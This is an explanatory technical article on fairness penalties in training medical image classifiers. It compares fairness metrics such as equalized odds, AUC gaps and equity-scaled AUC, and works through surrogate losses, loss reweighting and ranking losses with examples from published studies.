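# Fairness penalties in the training of medical image classifiers: their cost in accuracy, and how penalty weights and thresholds are chosen

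## How gaps between patient groups are measured

A medical image classifier is a program that estimates whether an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, shows a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from thousands of labelled images. Such a network can be accurate on average and still miss disease more often in women than in men, or raise more false alarms for White patients than for Hispanic ones. Researchers compare performance across characteristics such as sex, age, race and skin type, which are called sensitive attributes. Patients who share one value of a sensitive attribute form a subgroup, and a gap is the difference between subgroups in a stated measure of performance.

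A fairness penalty is a term added to the training objective that grows with the gap between patient groups, so that training reduces the gap along with the errors. Someone has to choose how much weight to give the penalty and how small a gap is acceptable, and closing the gap can reduce accuracy. All of this depends on how the gap is measured. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) counted 63 fairness metrics in work published between 2014 and 2024, only 19 of them designed for health care, in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. A handful of these metrics recur in medical imaging, and they often rank the same two models in opposite orders.

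### From image to score to diagnosis

A classifier gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1. Images that score above a decision threshold are classified as diseased, and those below it as healthy. Most studies use the same threshold for every patient.

Training sets the scores by minimising an average. The usual task loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{task}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

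where $p_i$ is the score of image $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the image shows the disease and 0 if it does not. A confident wrong score costs a lot, a confident right one almost nothing. The sensitive attribute appears nowhere in the formula, but subgroup size does have an effect, because the same sum splits into subgroup averages $L_g$, each weighted by the subgroup's share of the images:

$$L_{\text{task}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,L_g.$$

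FairVision is a public collection of eye scans from 10,000 patients, of whom 76.6% are White, 14.9% Black and 8.5% Asian. If an update to the network lowers the average loss of White patients by 0.01, raises that of Asian patients by 0.08 and leaves that of Black patients unchanged, the average loss over all patients changes by −0.0077 + 0.0068, or about −0.0009. The update therefore counts as an improvement even though it makes the network much worse for Asian patients.

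### Error rates at one decision threshold

Once the threshold is set, two rates describe the model's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR), which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of diseased images that the model classifies as diseased. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy images that it classifies as diseased, and specificity is 1 minus the FPR. The model misses more disease as the TPR falls and raises more false alarms as the FPR rises.

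Accuracy, the share of all images that the model classifies correctly, is a poor basis for comparing subgroups because it depends on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the disease. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) separates it from the other measures for this reason. A model with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 in two subgroups has an accuracy of 94% in the one where 5% of patients are ill and 88% in the one where half are.

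Demographic parity requires the model to classify the same share of each subgroup as diseased, or $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$, where $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction and $A$ is the sensitive attribute. The demographic parity gap is the difference between these shares, so it does not measure whether the predictions are correct. In *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) constructed a toy case in which the model flags equal shares of men and women but classifies 60% of the men and 30% of the women correctly.

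Demographic parity also penalises good models. If 10% of one subgroup and 20% of another have the disease, a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 0.10. Matos and colleagues still see a use for measures of this kind when the labels are suspect. Their example is a US model that predicted patients' health needs from their past health-care costs. Black patients had had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the model underestimated their needs. Any measure that relies on the labels being correct would have had the same error.

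Equalized odds requires TPR and FPR each to be the same in every subgroup: $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)$ for $y=0$ and for $y=1$. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the TPR to be the same. Real models never meet either requirement exactly, so researchers report a distance from equality, which they compute in more than one way.

The difference form takes the TPR gap and the FPR gap and keeps the larger. Fairlearn, a widely used software package, computes it this way, and *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection, writes out the same formula:

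$$\max\Big(\max_g \text{TPR}_g-\min_g \text{TPR}_g,\;\; \max_g \text{FPR}_g-\min_g \text{FPR}_g\Big).$$

The ratio form divides the smallest rate by the largest, averages the two ratios and subtracts the result from 1. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, report it:

$$1-\frac12\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g}+\frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right).$$

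Suppose model A has TPRs of 0.80 and 0.90 in two subgroups and FPRs of 0.05 and 0.10. The difference form gives 0.10, and the ratio form gives 1 − ½(0.889 + 0.5), or about 0.31. Model B has TPRs of 0.70 and 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in both subgroups.

| | TPR | FPR | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Model B | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

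Model A is fairer by the difference form and model B by the ratio form. The rankings differ because model A's false positive rates are small. Its rates of 0.05 in one group and 0.10 in the other differ by five false alarms per 100 healthy patients, but their ratio is one half. The ratio form gives this gap more weight than model B's 20 extra missed cases per 100 diseased patients.

Using specificity instead of FPR can also change the result considerably. Kurian and colleagues also report a score, higher for fairer models, that averages the ratio of the TPRs and the ratio of the specificities. For model A those ratios are 0.889 and 0.947, so the score is 0.92 out of 1, while the ratio form gives 0.31 for the same predictions. On real data, their untreated glaucoma model gets 0.874 by the score with specificities and 0.354 by the ratio form. Readers therefore need the formula to tell whether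 an "equalized odds" figure is large.

Two further problems affect every version. *FairTune* (2023) points out that a useless model can satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity. A model that calls every image healthy has no gap, because its TPR and FPR are 0 in every subgroup. Equalized odds also conflicts with predictive parity, which requires a positive call to be equally likely to be correct in every subgroup. If the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.10 in every subgroup, a positive call is correct 50% of the time where prevalence is 10% and 79% of the time where it is 30%. Matos and colleagues rate equalized odds "inadvisable despite being widely used", mainly because there is no agreed way to combine its two halves into one number. They prefer to report the TPR gap and the FPR gap side by side.

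### Ranking: the AUC and the measures built on it

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a decision threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank cases no better than chance, and 1 means every diseased case scores higher than every healthy one. A subgroup's AUC is calculated from that subgroup's images only.

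The AUC gap, the largest subgroup AUC minus the smallest, has become the standard summary in medical imaging. Its size does not show how the model arrived at it, as *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) notes. The gap narrows if the worse-served subgroup improves, but also if the better-served subgroup deteriorates, which philosophers call levelling down. That paper therefore reports each change in the gap next to the change in overall AUC. The same gap can also differ in clinical meaning depending on the AUCs themselves. Matos and colleagues observe that AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 do not have the same clinical meaning as AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, though the gap is 0.10 in both cases.

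The alternative to a gap is worst-group performance, the value of the chosen measure in the subgroup where it is worst. Making results worse for the other groups, known as levelling down, cannot improve it. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) reported overall AUC, AUC gap and worst-group AUC in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of eleven training methods on ten medical imaging datasets. They argued that worst-group AUC suits diagnosis better than the gap does because it fits the medical principles of doing good and avoiding harm.

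Equity-scaled AUC tries to put performance and parity into one number. It divides the overall AUC by 1 plus the summed distances of the subgroup AUCs from it:

$$\text{ES-AUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}}{1+\sum_g|\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_g|}.$$

In *MultiFair*, Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a glaucoma classifier that combines two kinds of eye image from FairVision. Its AUC was 86.07% overall, 88.05% for men and 84.39% for women. The AUCs for men and women differ from the overall AUC by 1.98 and 1.68 points, which add up to 0.0366 as a fraction. Dividing 86.07 by 1 plus this sum gives 83.03, the figure the paper reports.

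Equity-scaled AUC has more than one formula. *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of large pretrained models, replaces the sum in the denominator with the standard deviation of the subgroup AUCs, which gives about 84.5 on the same three numbers. *Fair Distillation* (2024) adds its own related measure, the largest difference between subgroup AUCs divided by the overall AUC, which is about 0.04 here. In the summed version, the penalty also grows with the number of subgroups. Five age bands that are each one point from the overall AUC produce a larger penalty than two sexes that are, so an equity-scaled AUC for age is not comparable with one for sex.

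A comparison from Zubair and colleagues' results shows how much the measures can differ. VGG is an older network that they trained on a single kind of eye image. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over six runs.

| Performance by sex | VGG | MultiFair |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 79.51 | 86.07 |
| AUC, men | 79.94 | 88.05 |
| AUC, women (worst group) | 79.12 | 84.39 |
| AUC gap | 0.82 | 3.66 |
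| Equity-scaled AUC | 78.54 | 83.03 |
| Equalized-odds gap, difference form | 4.60 | 6.32 |

VGG's AUC gap is less than a quarter of MultiFair's, and its equalized-odds gap is also somewhat smaller. MultiFair scores clearly higher on worst-group AUC and equity-scaled AUC. Women are better off with MultiFair, by five points of AUC, but men gain even more, so the gap is wider. Equity-scaled AUC correctly favors MultiFair here, but only because the gain in overall AUC outweighs the measure's penalty for differences between subgroups. It would also favor a model whose gain went entirely to the better-served subgroup, if the overall gain were large enough. Matos and colleagues advise against using equity-scaled AUC for now because its inventors gave little justification for it and no clinical validation. Of the ranking measures, they recommend only a direct comparison of subgroup AUCs, along with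 a check of calibration (whether, for example, about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 turn out to be ill).

### Equal AUC, unequal error rates

A subgroup's AUC depends only on the order of the scores within that subgroup. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, but the error rates can change if the decision threshold stays the same.

Two subgroups can have the same AUC but different error rates at the same threshold. In a small example, the first subgroup has four healthy patients with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and four diseased patients with scores of 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The diseased patient has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. The second subgroup has the same scores raised by 0.15, which leaves the AUC unchanged. At a threshold of 0.50, the model finds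 three of the four diseased patients in the first subgroup and raises no false alarms. In the second, it finds all four and raises one false alarm among the four healthy patients. The AUC gap is therefore zero, but the TPR and FPR gaps are both 0.25.

Real models behave much like this, at least for race. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for subgroup statistics, tested a single network on chest X-rays and found a significant difference between racial groups in the specificity of the label "No finding", but not in AUC. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether the pattern is general. They took nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and fitted a simple classifier on each one for each of 13 chest findings, which gave 117 models. Each model had one decision threshold, set to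 catch 80% of the diseased images in the validation data. They compared racial groups separately in two US collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. No model had a significant race gap in AUC in either collection. The FPR gap was significant in 107 models in MIMIC-CXR, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models in CheXpert, with a median of 6.

The errors differ between the groups as they would if scores were shifted. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms on 13 of 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and on 28 of 100 for White patients. It caught 50 of 100 findings in the Hispanic or Latino group and 70 of 100 in the White group, so neither group was simply better served. Kurian and colleagues call the higher rate of missed findings under-diagnosis and the higher rate of false alarms over-diagnosis,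 and argue that subgroup AUCs conceal both.

The null result on AUC is weaker evidence than it first appears. In MIMIC-CXR the median race gap in AUC was 0.060, and the gap would have had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant even before correction for the number of tests, so a true gap of several hundredths could have gone undetected. For age, the AUC gap within hospitals was significant in 64 of the 117 models, which means that those models rank patients better in some age groups than in others. The study also used simple classifiers on fixed features, whereas most fairness penalties are applied to networks that train all their layers.

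The same study shows that chance can produce small gaps. The difference between the largest and smallest subgroup values can never be negative, so noise alone makes it positive. In MIMIC-CXR, chance would have produced a median race gap in AUC of 0.046 with no true difference, which is most of the observed 0.060. Repeated X-rays of the same patient make false positives more likely when a test treats each image as independent. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was accidental, 52% of the FPR gaps were still significant at the 5% level under such a test, compared with 5% under a test that resampled whole patients. These problems may also affect older findings. Zong and colleagues reported in 2022 that AUC gaps were widespread across modalities, but they calculated the gaps directly from the largest and smallest subgroup values, and some of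 their datasets held only a few hundred scans.

### Where gaps come from

The first explanation people usually think of for a gap between patient groups is that one group has too few cases. Small subgroups have little weight in the task loss, and the network trains on few examples of how the disease looks in them. Zong and colleagues note that more than 90% of participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, have European ancestry. However, balancing the numbers does not reliably close the gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, the median race gap in false positive rate was 0.096, compared with 0.089 with the natural mix.

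Wrong labels, known as label noise, do particular damage when they are concentrated in one subgroup. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) reports experiments that simulated such errors in mammograms used to train a network to classify breast density. The effect on what the network learned depended on the size of the mislabelled subgroup and on how easily the network could distinguish it from the rest. Subgroup performance also differed notably depending on whether the validation images used to set the decision threshold had clean labels.

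Differences in prevalence can also shift one group's scores relative to another's. In the retinal scans for age-related macular degeneration that Zong and colleagues used, older patients have the disease more often. A network that can detect age from the scan may treat it as evidence of disease and give older patients higher scores, including healthy ones. Applying one threshold to all patients would then produce unequal error rates.

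Shortcuts are features that often appear with the disease in the training images but are not part of it. Xu and colleagues cite work on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to rely on the tube, and it then does well on patients already under treatment and badly on undiagnosed patients. If one subgroup tends to be treated later, the network misses more cases in that subgroup.

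A gap between patient groups sometimes reflects a difference between hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the test patients from all their chest X-ray datasets, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC, but none had one within either hospital. The proportions of the racial groups differed between the hospitals. Zong and colleagues think it is difficult or even impossible to separate all these causes in a given dataset, and they suspect this is why methods aimed at one cause so often fail.

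### Screening, triage and diagnosis

The appropriate measure depends on what happens to a patient after the model's prediction. For this reason, *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice of fairness metric as a policy decision. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* starts from the unequal harm done by missed diseases, which delay treatment, and false alarms, which cause anxiety and needless tests.

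Most people screened for a disease do not have it. In 2014 the World Health Organization set minimum requirements for a tuberculosis screening test, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. WHO's *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease* still uses them as a benchmark. WHO (2025) has since updated these profiles, partly because software can now read chest X-rays. The new profiles distinguish tests used alone from tests followed by a second test, according to the trade outlet Dark Daily. If 1,000 people are screened and 10 have tuberculosis, a test that just meets the 2014 minimums finds nine of the cases and sends 297 healthy people for further examination. In a subgroup of the same size, a TPR lower by 0.10 means one more missed case, while an FPR higher by 0.10 means another 99 healthy people called back. The TPR gap matters most for each person affected,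 which makes equal opportunity the natural requirement, but in screening a modest FPR gap affects far more people, and a measure that ignores it leaves out most of the people affected.

When places are short, triage decides who goes first, so patients from different subgroups compete with one another. A subgroup's AUC doesn't measure how its patients rank against those in other subgroups. In the example of the 16 patients above, four of the eight people in each subgroup are ill. If the four patients with the highest scores get urgent slots, three of the slots go to the higher-scoring subgroup, although the AUCs are equal. Zong and colleagues recommend looking at gaps between subgroups in zero-sum settings like this one, where giving a place to one patient takes it from another.

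In diagnosis there is usually no such contest. A correct call for one patient takes nothing from the next, so making the better-served subgroup worse helps nobody, and worst-group performance is the better guide. Both kinds of error count, and their relative weight differs by disease. Net benefit, the measure that Matos and colleagues recommend where there is a clear clinical rationale for it, makes that weight explicit:

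$$\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}-(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})\times w.$$

Here $w$ is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct detection. It equals the odds of disease above which a doctor would act. Model A has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 in one subgroup, and 0.90 and 0.10 in the other. Suppose 10% of each subgroup has the disease. If a doctor would act at a 10% risk, $w$ is 1/9, and the net benefit is 0.075 for the first subgroup and 0.080 for the second. If the treatment is dangerous and a doctor would act only at a 50% risk, $w$ is 1, and the same error rates give a net benefit of 0.035 for the first subgroup and none for the second, which had the slightly higher net benefit before.

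## How a fairness term enters the loss

The usual fairness penalty is a second quantity added to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{fair}}.$$

The fairness term $L_{\text{fair}}$ is usually zero when the chosen measure is equal across subgroups. The penalty weight λ sets how much extra task loss is acceptable for a given reduction in the fairness term. Some papers scale the two terms differently. *Loss-Conditioned Utility-Fairness Boundary Modeling for Medical Imaging*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses weights that add up to 1, $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{fair}}$. Apart from the overall scale, a λ of 0.5 in that form is equivalent to a λ of 1 in the additive form $L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{fair}}$, and 0.9 is equivalent to 9.

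Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of images, often 64 to 256, the software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's parameters. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A fairness term can therefore influence training only if it has a useful gradient.

### Why error rates need a surrogate

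The TPR gap and the FPR gap have no useful gradient. Suppose a diseased image scores 0.46 and the decision threshold is 0.50. Raising the score to 0.49 does not change the TPR, which jumps only when the score passes 0.50. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A fairness term made of the raw gaps would therefore give the optimiser no direction to move in, however large its weight λ.

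Developers train on a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the measure they care about, and use the real measure for testing. The most common surrogate replaces the share of diseased images that score above the threshold with the average score of diseased images. That average is a soft true positive rate (TPR), and the average score of healthy images is a soft false positive rate (FPR). Both vary smoothly with the scores.

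The simplest version adds the absolute differences in true and false positive rates between two subgroups, $|\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1|+|\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1|$, with soft rates in place of the actual ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies it to models that outline structures in an image, so the averages are over pixels. The paper also tests a soft form of demographic parity, the difference between the subgroups' average scores regardless of label.

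### The soft equalized-odds term

A closely related version compares each subgroup with the whole batch instead of with one other subgroup, which lets it handle any number of subgroups. The workshop paper defines it in two steps. For each subgroup $a$ and label $y$ (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy), it takes the mean score $\mu_{a,y}$ of the images with that label in that subgroup, and the mean score $\mu_y$ of all images with that label. The term is the average distance between them:

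$$L_{\text{EO}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,y)\in S}|\mu_{a,y}-\mu_y|.$$

$S$ is the set of subgroup and label pairs that occur in the batch, so a pair with no images drops out.

A batch of eight images is enough to show how the term behaves.

| Subgroup | Scores, diseased | Mean | Scores, healthy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.20 |

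The mean over all four diseased images is 0.70, and each subgroup's mean is 0.15 away from it. The healthy images have the same mean in both subgroups, so they contribute nothing. The term is therefore (0.15 + 0.15 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.075.

Each of the two distances is half the difference between the subgroup means, so the term equals $(\mu_{A,1}-\mu_{B,1})/4$. Each subgroup mean averages the scores of two diseased images, so the derivative of the term is +1/8 with respect to each of A's scores and −1/8 with respect to each of B's. Lowering a correct score in A by 0.01 therefore reduces the term as much as raising a score in B by 0.01.

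Cross-entropy works against the first of these changes. It is an average over eight images, and its derivative with respect to the score $p$ of a diseased image is $-1/(8p)$. For A's diseased images the two add up to

$$\frac{1}{8}\Big(\lambda-\frac{1}{p}\Big).$$

While λ is below $1/p$, the sum is negative and training still raises the score, but once λ exceeds $1/p$, training lowers it. The sign changes at λ = 1.11 for the image that scores 0.9 and at 1.25 for the one that scores 0.8. With λ at 2, training would lower the score of any diseased image in A that scored above 0.5, for as long as A's mean stayed above B's, which is how a penalty can produce levelling down.

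The effect on A is somewhat milder once the step from network to score is included. The network produces an unbounded logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which software converts to a score $p$ between 0 and 1. A given change in the logit moves a score near 0.5 much more than a score near 0.9. Measured on the logits, the fairness term pushes B's two images up about twice as hard, in total, as it pushes A's two down. The crossing points stay the same because the conversion scales the cross-entropy and fairness gradients by the same factor. The subgroups also share one set of parameters, so a step that helps the network recognise the disease in B may raise A's scores as well.

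The crossing point also depends on the make-up of the batch. In a batch of $N$ images, $n$ of them diseased images from the higher-scoring of two subgroups, the crossing point is $4n/(Np)$. In the batch of eight, $n$ is 2 and the formula gives $1/p$. In a batch of 64 with only two diseased images from subgroup A, the crossing points fall to 0.14 and 0.16. A λ that has a mild effect on a dataset where half the patients are ill can therefore have a severe effect on one where the disease is rare.

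The exact formula matters as much. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro et al., 2026) uses the same average over subgroup and label pairs in its theory but computes it on logits. The table gives the λ above which each version outweighs cross-entropy on A's two diseased images in the batch of eight.

| Fairness term | Image scoring 0.9 | Image scoring 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
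| Average over pairs, on scores | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Plain sum of the two differences, on scores | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average over pairs, on logits | 0.10 | 0.20 |

All three are reasonable soft versions of equalized odds, but the same λ can be ten times as strong in one as in another. To account for this, Özbulak and colleagues gave each fairness term its own range of penalty weights, based on the size of its gradient.

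### How closely the surrogate follows the gap

The same soft TPR gap can correspond to different real gaps, depending on the decision threshold. The diseased images in the batch of eight have a soft gap of 0.30. At a threshold of 0.45, the model detects all four and the real gap is zero. At 0.55 it detects both of A's and one of B's, a gap of 0.50. At 0.70 it detects both of A's and neither of B's, a gap of 1. Conversely, if A's diseased images scored 0.9 and 0.3 and B's both scored 0.6, the soft gap would be zero, but at a threshold of 0.50 the model would miss half of A's cases and none of B's.

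Even so, minimising the soft term tends to reduce the real gap. The workshop paper tested this on retinal maps, with sex as the sensitive attribute, by training a single network that takes the two loss weights as an extra input, so that one model can cover many weightings. Shifting weight towards fairness reduced the equalized-odds gap on the test images. In a control that replaced the fairness term with a second copy of cross-entropy, the test results varied little with the weights, so the reduction came from the fairness term and not from the network design.

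Computing the fairness term on batches also adds noise. In the glaucoma scans that Luo, Khan and colleagues (2023) released with *FairVision*, 48.7% of patients have the disease and fewer than one in ten are Asian, so a random batch of 64 holds two or three diseased scans from Asian patients. The subgroup mean is calculated from those few scores. Because the term uses absolute distances, random variation in that mean adds to the penalty even when the subgroups do not truly differ. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same upward bias in the gaps that researchers report after training. Larger batches reduce the noise, and the workshop paper used batches of 256 images.

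A surrogate can also fall sharply without benefiting patients. FairCLIP is a fairness method for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its fairness term uses the Sinkhorn distance to compare the match scores between retinal images and their clinical notes in each subgroup with those in the whole batch. This distance is roughly how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, reran the method on the original data, three times per setting. The figures below are for race, and the comparison model was trained the same way but without the fairness term.

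| | Without the fairness term | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn distance, Black patients | 12,182 | 31 |
| Sinkhorn distance, Asian patients | 4,782 | 29 |
| Equalized-odds gap, points | 12.1 | 14.9 |
| Overall AUC, % | 70.1 | 66.3 |

The distances fell almost to zero, but the equalized-odds gap rose. The rise could easily be chance, since the gap's standard deviation between runs was 7.0 points without the term and 3.3 with it. Bakker and colleagues also found that the published code did not match the published formula. Their corrected version cut the gap between men and women from 6.2 points to 3.4 with almost no change in AUC, although the variation between runs was as large as the improvement. For race, it lowered the AUC to 59.5% and left the gap about the same.

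The most likely reason is that the fairness term compares how well each subgroup's images match their own notes, regardless of who is ill. The diagnosis depends on whether an image lies closer to a text that mentions glaucoma or to one that rules it out, so two subgroups can have identical match scores and very different error rates.

Özbulak and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which a small gap hides larger differences that cancel out. In many classifiers, the last layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that earlier layers extract from the image. The difference between two subgroups' average logits is therefore the sum of the differences in each feature's average contribution. If the only differences are that one feature adds 0.8 more to the logit in subgroup A and another adds 0.8 less, the average logits agree and the fairness term is zero, although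 the network relies on different evidence in the two subgroups. Özbulak and colleagues proposed an extra penalty on the absolute difference in each feature's contribution, averaged over the features, so that opposite differences no longer cancel.

They tested the extra penalty on skin-lesion images by sex and on retinal maps by race, using three equalized-odds surrogates and 960 trained models. Without the penalty, between 63% and 83% of the feature differences cancelled out. Adding it cut the equalized-odds gap in all six comparisons, by 9.0% to 38.7% of its former size, while balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) changed by at most 0.40 points. For the soft term on skin lesions, the gap fell from 5.5 points to 4.2.

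Those reductions are probably somewhat overstated. Each surrogate alone had five settings of λ, while each combination with the extra penalty had twenty-five, and the comparison picked the setting and threshold with the smallest gap on the test images. With five times as many models to choose from, the combinations would tend to show a smaller gap even if the extra penalty did nothing. The fall in cancellation is harder to explain this way, because the comparison didn't select models for it.

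### Reweighting the loss

Another way to build fairness into the loss is to leave out the separate term and count some images more than others. Fair identity scaling, which Luo and colleagues proposed in the FairVision paper, multiplies each image's cross-entropy $\ell_i$ by a weight that changes from batch to batch:

$$L_{\text{FIS}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[(1-c)\,s^I_i+c\,s^G_i\big]\,\ell_i.$$

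The individual weight $s^I_i$ is $e^{\ell_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\ell_j}$ over all images $j$ in the batch $B$, so images with larger losses count more. The group weight $s^G_i$ is the same for everyone in a subgroup and grows with the distance between that subgroup's losses and the losses of all patients. This distance is again a measure of how far one set of numbers would have to move to match the other. The loss has no λ, but it has a mixing weight $c$ that runs from 0, for individual weights only, to 1, for group weights only.

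For a diseased image, $e^{\ell_i}$ is $1/p$. In the batch of eight, B's image scoring 0.5 therefore gets 1.8 times the individual weight of A's image scoring 0.9. Both weights are positive, so training still raises the score of every diseased image, as long as the software treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient. The better-served subgroup can do worse only indirectly, when the network uses its capacity for other patients.

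The group weight is less intuitive. If the distance is the average amount by which a subgroup's losses would have to move to match the batch's distribution, two subgroups of equal size are always equally far from the batch they make up. In the batch of eight, both group weights are exactly one half, although B's losses are clearly higher. When the sizes differ, the smaller subgroup is further from the batch and gets the larger weight, whether its losses are higher or lower than the other subgroup's. Models often perform worse on small subgroups, but not always. In the glaucoma scans, Asian patients were the smallest racial subgroup but had the highest AUC under ordinary training, at 83.8%, against 79.7% for White and 76.5% for Black patients.

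The value of $c$ is also misleading, because the individual weights add up to 1 over the batch, while the group weights add up to 1 over the subgroups. In a batch of 64 with three subgroups, the average individual weight is about 0.016 and the average group weight about 0.33. Unless the software rescales them, a $c$ of 0.5 gives the individual part less than a twentieth of the total weight.

Luo and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5 after testing values from 0 to 1, and report that the mixture beat either kind of weight alone. The differences were small. For macular degeneration, the AUC varied within a band of about 1.4 points across all values of $c$. The results against ordinary training, averaged over five runs of a network trained on retinal photographs, look like this for race:

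| | Ordinary training | Fair identity scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration: overall AUC | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| Macular degeneration: AUC, Black patients | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Macular degeneration: equalized-odds gap | 42.4 | 35.5 |
| Glaucoma: overall AUC | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Glaucoma: AUC, Black patients | 76.5 | 77.7 |
| Glaucoma: equalized-odds gap | 9.45 | 9.41 |

The model ranked Black patients more accurately in both diseases with no loss in overall AUC, but the glaucoma error rates stayed as unequal as before, as one would expect from a method that does not compare error rates. GroupDRO, an older method that concentrates training on the subgroup with the highest loss, reduced the macular degeneration gap further, to 30.8 points, but the AUC for Black patients fell to 73.7%.

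Fair identity scaling is still in use. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) use it to train the shared layers of their network before they fit a separate classifier for each subgroup.

### Ranking losses

A ranking loss works on pairs of images, one diseased and one healthy, and penalises the network when the diseased one does not score higher by a sufficient margin. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, built a fairness method on this idea. Their measure, pairwise fairness, is the probability that a diseased patient from a given subgroup scores higher than a healthy patient from the whole dataset:

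$$P\big(f(x)>f(x')\;\big|\;x\in G_i^{+},\;x'\in G^{-}\big),$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $G_i^{+}$ the diseased images of subgroup $i$ and $G^{-}$ all healthy images. The gap is the highest value among the subgroups minus the lowest.

Pairwise fairness differs from a subgroup's AUC because it compares the subgroup's diseased patients with the healthy patients of all subgroups. In the earlier example of 16 patients, the second subgroup had the first one's scores raised by 0.15, and the AUC gap was zero. Against all eight healthy patients, the first subgroup's diseased patients score higher in 28 of 32 comparisons, with one tie counted as a loss, and the second subgroup's in 31, so pairwise fairness is 0.88 for the first and 0.97 for the second. It therefore detects a shift in scores that the AUC gap misses, but only among the diseased. If only one subgroup's healthy patients had their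 scores raised, the pairwise gap would not reflect the extra false alarms in that subgroup, because every subgroup's diseased patients are compared with the same healthy patients.

In each batch, the method computes pairwise fairness for every subgroup, selects the subgroup with the lowest value, and trains on that subgroup's pairs alone:

$$L=\frac1n\sum\max(0,\;x_n-x_p+m).$$

Here $x_p$ is the output for a diseased image from the selected subgroup, $x_n$ the output for a healthy image from any subgroup, $n$ the number of pairs and $m$ the margin. The loss replaces cross-entropy, so the method has no λ either. The loss depends heavily on the margin. In the batch of eight, every diseased image already scores higher than every healthy one, so with a margin of zero the loss is zero, even though the soft equalized-odds term gives a gap of 0.30 between the same subgroups. With a margin of 0.5,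 subgroup B's diseased images have a loss of 0.15.

Lin and colleagues compared the method with cross-entropy on four large datasets: chest X-rays for COVID-19 and for chest abnormalities, and eye photographs for glaucoma and macular degeneration. They measured 17 gaps, some between single subgroups and some between combinations such as age and race. Fifteen narrowed, twelve by more than 35%. The gap between Black patients and all others on the chest abnormality X-rays widened by 32%, and a gap between men and women in macular degeneration, already close to zero, widened by 5%.

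As the paper says, AUC mostly changed by less than 1% of its value. On the COVID-19 X-rays, however, it fell by 2.0% in the comparison by age, 2.4% by race and 2.5% by age and race together, and in glaucoma it rose by up to 2.3%. All of the gaps are in pairwise fairness, which the training method targets, so the results do not show whether error rates at a fixed threshold became more equal.

### The worst-group margin

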